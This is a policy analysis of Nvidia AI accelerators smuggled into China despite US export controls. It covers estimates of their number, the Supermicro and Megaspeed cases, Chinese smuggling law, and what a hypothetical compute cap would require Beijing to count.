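# China's toleration of smuggled AI chips and the cost of counting them later

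## The chips, the rules they break and what a compute cap would have to count

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The most sought-after accelerators come from the American company Nvidia, and US export controls have barred its leading chips from the Chinese market since 2022. Some still reach China through buyers and middlemen in other countries. Outside estimates of their number differ widely, and the Chinese government publishes no count.

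Beijing may gain something by leaving these chips uncounted. Whether it does is a separate question from whether it could count them quickly if it changed its mind, and from whether the missing count would undermine a Chinese promise to limit AI computing power. No such promise is publicly known, so any limit discussed below is hypothetical. The answers depend on what the chips do, whose rules they break, and what a government would have to know under a limit.

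### What an accelerator does

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying very large grids of numbers. Few of those multiplications depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once. Developers prize Nvidia's chips for this ability, as The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* explains. The chips also have fast memory and fast links to their neighbors, which matter when thousands of them train one model. Most AI developers also have years of code written for Nvidia's software, and a Chinese company that moves to a domestic accelerator such as Huawei's Ascend has to rework some of that code.

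A count of chips that ignores their types would be a poor guide to computing power, so mixed stocks need a common unit. US regulators use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives Nvidia's H100 a TPP of 15,832. Dividing by eight gives 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is one H100-equivalent (H100e). The newer B200, at 36,000 TPP, comes to about 2.3 H100e. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and so counts as one H100e, though its better memory makes it faster at many real tasks.

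### The US controls from 2022 to 2026

The US first restricted exports of Nvidia's high-end chips to China in August 2022, according to The Korea Times. Sweeping rules followed that October, which Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. Nvidia responded by making slower versions of its chips that fell just under the new limits.

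A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these rules, targeted those versions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The old test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rules replaced it with a test of performance density, meaning processing power relative to the chip's area, and extended license requirements to 43 countries to catch transshipment. The 2023 rules also covered companies located elsewhere but headquartered in China.

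Nvidia then designed the H20, which Caixin Global (2025) describes as an even lower-performance chip made for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 too (Fortune, 2025). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it. It put nothing comparable in the rule's place for eighteen months.

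US policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS set the formal terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. An independent US laboratory must test the goods before export, and the buyer must screen remote users.

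A US official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Reuters reports that licensing data a House committee later released show approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The number of chips that arrived may be lower.

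The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Diversion means redirecting to China a chip sold for a permitted destination. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. These must include the product, quantity, final destination and end users, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries facing a new license requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities. Countries that tolerate evasion of the rule may face import restrictions or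 tighter licensing, according to the official text.

The same rule also covers chips that never enter China. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere outside the United States will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s, and the capacity of linked sites is added together. Data centers already above this threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt.

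BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, but lawyers doubt this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable. The older guidance makes it hard to treat every past rental as a knowing breach, though shipping a controlled chip into China without a license is a much clearer case.

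### Four sources of computing power

Chinese companies draw on legal imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Legal imports include the licensed H20s and H200s and all chips bought before the controls took effect. Domestic chips are those of Huawei and its Chinese competitors, although foreign factories have made some of these designs. The November rule narrows that route. Chinese customers use the rented chips remotely. The Korea Times, citing S&P Global, reports that Chinese technology companies lease roughly 65 percent of data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor.

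This report covers only smuggled chips, meaning accelerators that someone physically moved into China in breach of US export controls, whether or not the move also broke Chinese law. Few are carried in luggage. GZERO Media reports that US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of routing Nvidia-powered servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers to fool American inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

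Chips from the four sources are hard to tell apart once they are in a server hall. One firm may deal in chips from two of the sources. US authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted chips to China, yet until November companies in Singapore could buy the same chips for their own data centers without a license. A chip's model doesn't settle its legal status either. The January rule eased exports only from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license to send an H200 on to China from a third country. Of two identical H200s in neighboring Chinese racks, one could therefore have been exported legally and the other illegally. Telling them apart takes serial numbers and sales records, and the hairdryer shows that serial numbers can be tampered with.

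Billing records are a weak guide to where chips end up. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore rose 80 percent to $10.1 billion in one quarter of 2025. Nvidia said that it almost always ships those goods elsewhere and that US-based customers accounted for 99 percent of the revenue from controlled data center products billed there.

### What Chinese law punishes

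Breaching a US export rule is not in itself an offence in China. The Chinese government rejects the premise of such rules, and its foreign ministry called the November measure economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Global Times reported. The resale of smuggled chips inside China, known as the gray market, is largely open. According to GZERO Media, local vendors can legally sell the chips once they are in the country, and purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes appear in public records.

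Article 82 of China's Customs Law defines smuggling as evading customs supervision to avoid tax or to get around China's own import and export restrictions. Article 153 of the Criminal Law makes smuggling ordinary goods a crime once the unpaid tax reaches a threshold, which a 2014 judicial interpretation set at 100,000 yuan for an individual and 200,000 for a company. Chips and servers generally enter China free of customs duty, so the tax at stake is mostly value-added tax at 13 percent. At that rate, an individual reaches the criminal threshold with about 770,000 yuan of undeclared goods, less than the price of one server with eight H100s.

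A smuggled chip's status in Chinese law depends partly on how it was imported. If the importer described it truthfully and paid the tax, he probably committed no offence in China, even if his supplier broke American rules. If he declared it as something cheaper, or hid it in a truck from Hong Kong (a separate customs territory), he may have committed a crime. Beijing's recent curbs on Nvidia imports could add another ground for prosecution, depending on their legal form.

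The claim that resale is lawful also needs qualifying. Article 155 of the Criminal Law treats buying directly from a smuggler, in large enough amounts, as smuggling. It would not apply to the later owner of a chip that was lawfully imported, or in most cases to someone several sales removed from the border. A data center that bought its servers directly from the person who misdeclared them is in a weaker legal position, and might well hesitate to tell an official where they came from.

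It is unclear how often customs pursues such people. Chambers' *Import and Export Criminal Cases*, an overview in a directory of law firms, counts 231 publicised smuggling judgments in China in 2025. Tax evasion cases outnumbered those involving prohibited or restricted goods by two to one, and mostly involved luxury tobacco, alcohol and clothing. In one, a man who organised the resale of duty-free goods and evaded some 447,000 yuan in duties received a two-year suspended sentence. A defendant who sent more than 325 tons of controlled metals abroad under false descriptions was sentenced to 17 years in prison. The overview mentions no chip case. This is weak evidence of leniency because the tally covers only publicised judgments, but it suggests that the enforcement drive was aimed at strategic minerals leaving the country.

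### Who in the Chinese state would do the counting

Responsibility for accelerators is spread across several bodies, and each deals with a different stage in a chip's life.

| Body | What it does that bears on accelerators |
|---|---|
| General Administration of Customs | Takes import declarations, collects tax at the border and investigates smuggling |
| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates online services and data security, and takes filings from providers of public AI services |
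| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Oversees the electronics and telecoms industries and licenses commercial data center operators |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans investment, reviews large projects and their energy use, and steers where data centers go |
| Ministry of Commerce | Runs trade policy and China's own export controls, and can forbid companies to comply with foreign rules that it judges improperly extraterritorial |
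| Local governments | Approve land and construction, pay subsidies and sometimes own computing centers |

None of these jobs involves keeping a register, meaning a maintained list of accelerators by type, quantity, owner and location. Customs deals with a server once, at the border, and has no routine reason to track it through later resales. A city government may know every building in its computing park but know little about what the tenants have installed.

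### Three kinds of compute cap

How much that matters depends on which kind of compute cap a government agrees to. A compute cap is an agreed limit on computing power, and it could apply to the stock of chips, new purchases or the size of a single training run.

A cap on the stock of chips demands the most of a state. It has to count every accelerator it holds, weighted by type, and report the total in a baseline declaration, which others use to judge its later conduct. It then has to update the register as chips arrive, fail or are scrapped. Inspectors can visit the declared chips to check that they exist, but it is much harder to establish completeness, meaning that the declaration leaves nothing out. Smuggled chips bear directly on completeness.

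A cap on new purchases would exclude chips already in the country. The government would need figures for legal imports, domestic production and continued smuggling. It would also have to distinguish chips new to the country from those resold within it, because a gray-market sale of a three-year-old H100 adds nothing to national capacity. That would require some record of serial numbers or dates of entry, at least for the larger deals.

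A limit on training runs would require less counting. The computation in a run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed achieved, and the duration. Suppose the limit were 10^26 operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report. At 40 percent of peak speed, one H100 performs about 6 × 10^21 8-bit operations in 90 days, so a developer would need about 16,000 of them to reach the limit in that time. A cluster at the November rule's threshold of 758 H100s would perform about a twentieth of the operations needed. The government could ignore university laboratories and small resellers, and keep a list of large sites and evidence of how long each job ran.

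However, developers can link several medium-sized sites into one run, which is presumably why BIS adds up capacity across linked data centers in its own rule. A Chinese company can also train abroad on rented chips, and a list of sites inside China would miss that run. If the cap applied to the company instead of the territory, Beijing would have to get figures for runs abroad from its own firms or from the foreign companies that rent them the chips.

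## How many smuggled chips China may hold

A cap on China's stock of chips would need a starting figure, and for smuggled chips there are only outside estimates. The most detailed is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. Epoch believes there is a 90 percent chance that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

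Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from the number of chips leaving legal supply chains outside China and from the number on sale inside the country. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. For each estimate, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for every uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a range of possible totals.

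### Adding up the cases of diversion

Epoch AI began with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted or gone missing. Together, the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 H100e, or 89 percent. The other ten range from an alleged 10,000 H100s to six older A100s handled by a college student.

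Some of these chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, where prosecutors had brought charges, Epoch assumed that smugglers had diverted between half and all of $2.5 billion worth of servers. For Megaspeed, where it had only press reports, it allowed for between none and all of 50,000 missing chips. It then cut the total again to account for false or exaggerated reports, treating about 80 percent of the reporting as accurate. Finally, it divided by the estimated share of smuggling that journalists and the authorities have detected, which had a median of about 25 percent. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

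A simplified version of this calculation, which is not Epoch's own, shows how much the result depends on the last step. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is about 106,000 H100e, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the remaining cases add 30,000. Eighty percent of the total is 153,000. The middle column of the table divides that number by three possible detection rates. The columns on either side give the results if none or all of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

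| Share of smuggling detected | No Megaspeed chips diverted | Half diverted | All diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 million | 1.53 million | 1.97 million |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80 percent to 10 percent multiplies the estimated total by eight, while fully resolving the Megaspeed question would change it by less than a factor of two.

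Nobody can observe the detection rate directly, because it depends on how many shipments went undetected. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for other offences, including 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes his earlier shipments. Its main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

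A large new smuggling case also leaves the total uncertain, because it might mean that investigators are finding most of the trade or that much of it is still hidden. If many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China came from shipments that prosecutors had already traced, that would suggest that few shipments had escaped notice. Epoch says that some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, but it cannot tell how many.

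Location data would be a more direct measure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, Nvidia said at the end of November 2026 that it would begin requiring buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies where their servers are. The requirement should reveal more about future sales than about chips that have already disappeared.

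### Estimating sales inside China

Epoch AI made its resale estimate by multiplying the number of gray-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells. The evidence comes mainly from journalists. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described an order of 2,000.

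Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number. In the model, each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when Washington had blocked sales of the H20, Epoch allowed for some much larger vendors, because the Financial Times had reported that one company moved almost $400 million of chips in those months.

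A rough calculation shows how uncertain these inputs are. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, with both numbers near the middle of their 2024 ranges on a logarithmic scale, they would sell 120,000 in a year. Epoch assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and that end users arrange the rest, so the total smuggled would be about 146,000. But 38 vendors selling 204 chips each would sell fewer than 8,000, and 150 vendors selling 12,000 each would sell 1.8 million.

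The vendors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the simulation varies both the market as a whole and each seller within it. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, but the interval is still wide, from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Given the 153,000 H100e left after discounting the diversion cases, that interval is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 7 to 67 percent, so the market evidence does little to narrow that rate, which is the most important unknown.

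Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on diversion. A few very large totals pull the average of each simulation above its median, which is why the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are largely independent. However, both methods use some of the same press reports. Pooling the two sets of totals instead of averaging them would have given a wider range.

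The low end is also uncertain. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its interval starts at 290,000, and the diversion method alone gives about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 180,000.

### Why the other estimates are weak confirmation

Two other public estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch's. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covers only 2024 and has a median estimate of about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates a total of 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 193,500 to 1.345 million.

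| Median estimate, in H100e | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Smuggled in 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total, rounded | No estimate | 452,000 | 660,000 |

Much of the difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. ChinaTalk took CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each chip as one H100e. CNAS assumed about a third were older, slower A100s, so the same chips come to only 103,000 H100e in Epoch's comparison. For 2025, Epoch assumes about half the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. Its estimate rises from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, but their total computing power triples.

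The three estimates also share inputs. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale model uses CNAS's vendor numbers and sales volumes. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch rely on the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in smuggled chips and on the Supermicro indictment. A mistake in the CNAS assumptions would affect all three estimates, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

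A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30 percent, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000, after the Supermicro charges became public.

A second ChinaTalk author provides a more independent check from the demand side, estimating that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100e of computing power to train and run their models. The supply-side article reached nearly the same total, and its author says the two compared notes only after finishing. However, the supply-side total includes about a million H100e rented abroad, and that figure is also very uncertain. The total could be right even if the smuggled part were much too high or too low, because an error in the rented part could cancel it out.

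### The share of China's computing power

Epoch AI describes the nearly 300,000 H100e in its list of cases as about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic stock of roughly 1.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk puts that stock at about 1.36 million, with 460,000 from legal imports and 904,000 from domestic chips. Adding Epoch's estimates of smuggled chips to each total gives the smuggled shares below. Epoch did not calculate these shares, but they fit its description of its median estimate as roughly a third of China's computing power and its upper estimate as a majority.

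| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Share with a 1.2 million baseline | Share with a 1.36 million baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 19% | 18% |
| 660,000 H100e | 35% | 33% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 57% | 54% |

The choice of baseline affects the smuggled share much less than the smuggling estimate does. Counting chips rented abroad would change the share more than the choice of baseline does. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.03 million H100e for those chips lowers the middle estimate of the share from 33 to 22 percent.

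The smuggled share also depends on the unit used to measure computing power. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because an H20 performs far fewer operations per second than an H100. That count greatly understates how well the H20 runs finished models, since it has large, fast memory, so smuggled chips probably provide a smaller share of the capacity for that work. ChinaTalk doubts that domestic chips deliver their promised performance, and if they don't, the smuggled share is higher than estimated. It also notes that Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, which may make large clusters of them harder to keep running. Its totals do not subtract chips that have burned out.

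An official Chinese figure provides a loose comparison. According to a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article, a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if they were counting 8-bit operations. The higher number is more than the legal and domestic stock but less than Epoch's median total with smuggled chips included. It is also unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

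### What prosecutors have established about Supermicro

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro over the scheme with the dummy servers. They allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of those it ordered at the defendants' direction went on to China. They give a much smaller specific sum for diverted servers, which The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports as at least $510 million from late April to mid-May 2025. With Epoch's mix of chips, those servers would hold about 29,000 H100e, roughly a fifth of the 141,000 in Epoch's list.

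One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but the published accounts do not show that he admitted to a particular number of chips. Epoch had already assumed that at least half of the servers were diverted, so the plea gives little reason to change its median estimate.

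The case against the other two men is unresolved. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and that Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it has moved to March 2027, but this is a single report from a minor outlet.

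Supermicro is not a defendant, and its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls the alleged conduct a breach of company policies. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

### The missing Megaspeed chips

The evidence on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is weaker. The 50,000 chips in Epoch's list are the difference between two numbers in press reports. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The rest may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not check.

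US authorities have taken a firmer public position since Epoch published its estimate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) confirmed on 16 November that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, but announced no charges. It also disclosed that American agents and Singaporean officials had inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, the month in which Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

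A week later, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It cited a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than a finding that chips had reached China (The Free Press Journal, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*).

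Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. According to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*, Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They did warn her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and they are still investigating the company.

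Megaspeed received more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips in the eight months after July 2025, despite Nvidia's sales block, according to shipping records reported by The Business Times. At the average price of Megaspeed's earlier imports, that would be roughly 24,000 processors. Some are probably already in the total of 136,000, and their arrival at Megaspeed does not show that they went on to China.

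### Smaller cases and the gap in 2026

The best-documented cases are much smaller. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI lists his company, Hao Global, with 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, less than 1 percent of Epoch's total. The US attorney said officers had seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and stopped about $100 million more from going overseas, so the value reported in a headline can be far higher than the value of the chips delivered.

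C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, around half a percent of the value of the purchases in the Supermicro case.

More cases have emerged since April 2026. In August, Taiwan charged nine people over 74 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, worth nearly $40 million, The Business Times reports. At eight chips per server, that is about 1,400 H100e. Tom's Hardware mentions a larger case in California, where police arrested a technology executive accused of smuggling $300 million worth of Nvidia servers. If the mix of chips was the same as in the Supermicro case, those servers would come to about 17,000 H100e. Epoch's figure of 660,000 already allows for undetected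 smuggling before the end of 2025, so adding any of these chips that entered China by then would count them twice.

No public estimate based on evidence from 2026 appears to exist. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 calculation that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, but this covers all chips, including those China makes itself. It is also unclear whether smuggling rose or fell in 2026. Epoch thought that the disruption of several large operations might reduce it, and the prospect of legal H200s gave Chinese buyers less reason to pay a smuggler's markup. But legal sales were slow to start, and buyers who could not wait still had a reason to use the gray market.

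## The view that Beijing gains by not recording the chips

Outsiders have to estimate the number of smuggled chips because Beijing publishes no count and may not have one. On one view, this suits the Chinese government because the chips are valuable, a list of them could endanger the supply, and Beijing has had no pressing need for one. This would be deliberate non-recording, in which a government chooses not to collect, combine or acknowledge information it could obtain. Nobody seems to have published the full argument for AI chips, so this section assembles it from evidence about Chinese chip production, the conduct of officials and comparable cases.

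### The gap that smuggled chips fill

Chinese factories can't yet replace what smugglers bring in. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. With Epoch's high estimate for Huawei and its low one for Nvidia, the figure rises to 6 percent.

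The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in quantity. Half of Huawei's chips for 2026 will probably use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 more use smuggled HBM. That leaves about 240,000 with HBM made in China. Going by the chips' published speeds, those with foreign memory account for roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing output, so part of the domestic supply depends on smuggling too. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

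The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result for 2026 using assumptions that it called very aggressive. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates at the time, and 2 million in 2026. Under those assumptions, Huawei's output in 2026 would still be only 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch now thinks that Huawei did make about 800,000 chips in 2025, so production has grown faster than most observers expected but has not closed the gap with Nvidia.

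Nvidia sells to the whole world, however, and China could meet its own needs without matching Nvidia's output, so it is more useful to compare Huawei's output with the smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 was 480,000 smuggled H100e, more than half of what it expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The average smuggled chip in 2025 was equal to about 1.7 H100e and the average Huawei chip in 2026 is equal to about 0.6, so replacing one smuggled chip would take roughly three Ascends. Smugglers were already bringing in Nvidia's B200 in 2025, and Epoch doesn't expect an Ascend to come close to the B200's peak speed until late 2028.

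Software adds to the value of Nvidia's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. Many Chinese teams used Huawei's chips to run finished models and saved their Nvidia chips for large training runs. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

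This dependence may be easing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training on Huawei's, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). If other developers can do the same, the smuggled supply will matter less and Beijing will have less reason to protect it.

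### How a list could endanger the supply

A register of the chips wouldn't have to name their suppliers, but a chip's type alone could show that it was smuggled. The US has never allowed Nvidia to sell the B200 to China, so if a register showed a Chinese company with B200s in a Chinese data center, somebody must have broken American rules to get them there. Officials would also want to record serial numbers so that they didn't count a resold chip twice. Nvidia could match those numbers to its sales records to find the first buyer, and US investigators could then trace the middlemen.

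If Washington obtained such a register, it could put the chips' Chinese owners on its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a license before selling them American technology. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which reportedly bought Nvidia H200s, has little more to lose because it has been on that list for many years, but a large internet company with foreign investors and overseas data centers has much more at stake.

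Exposure has already hurt China. After allegations about Nvidia and Megaspeed became public in autumn 2026, the US introduced the November controls on smuggling and remote access, which have slowed the development of some Chinese AI models, Anews reports. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed data center chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The timing doesn't prove that the scandal caused Nvidia to stop, but it suggests that exposing a smuggling route can also put China's access to legal and rented chips at risk.

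Washington can also find smuggling routes without a Chinese register. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases came to light through American investigators, journalists and shipping records. The case against a register should therefore count only what the US would learn from it and would not have found out otherwise. A leaked register would reveal a great deal if outsiders have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, the share assumed in Epoch's median estimate, but much less if they have detected 80 percent.

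A register could embarrass Beijing too. On 12 November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's scientific and technological progress "relies on independent innovation and open cooperation" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026). That claim would be harder to maintain if an official register showed that a third of the country's AI computing power came from smuggled Nvidia chips. Denials would also be harder, though a spokesperson could still truthfully say that she knew nothing about a register that another ministry kept secret.

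### When recording would pay

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Recording the chips now pays if

*p* × *D* + *V* > *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that China will later agree to a compute cap that requires a count, *D* is the extra cost of counting late instead of now, and *V* is the value of a register for domestic planning. On the other side, *q* is the additional chance of exposure that a register creates, and *L* is the loss if that happens. The rule leaves out the cost of compiling the register, which would make recording slightly less attractive.

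Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers in the table are invented. The $8 billion for *L* is loosely based on the price of one year's smuggled chips, calculated from Epoch's estimate for 2025 and the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case. With these numbers, the benefit of recording is $0.3 billion plus 10 percent of $2 billion, or $0.5 billion. The expected loss is 15 percent of $8 billion, or $1.2 billion, so Beijing does better by not recording. The third column shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, to make the benefit equal the expected loss.

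| Input | Invented value | Break-even value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a future cap (*p*) | 10% | 45% | 4.5 times higher |
| Extra cost of counting late (*D*) | $2 billion | $9 billion | 4.5 times higher |
| Planning value (*V*) | $0.3 billion | $1 billion | 3.3 times higher |
| Added chance of exposure (*q*) | 15% | 6.25% | 2.4 times lower |
| Loss if exposed (*L*) | $8 billion | $3.3 billion | 2.4 times lower |

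In this example, a change in the risk or cost of exposure reverses the result most easily. Suppose officials kept the register on isolated computers, replaced the owners' names with codes and left out serial numbers. If that reduced the added chance of exposure from 15 to 5 percent, the expected loss would fall to $0.4 billion and recording the chips would bring a net gain. The case for not recording them therefore depends heavily on how confident Beijing is that it can keep the register secret. It might have good reason for doubt, because thousands of companies and local officials would have to supply the information, and some would talk about having been asked.

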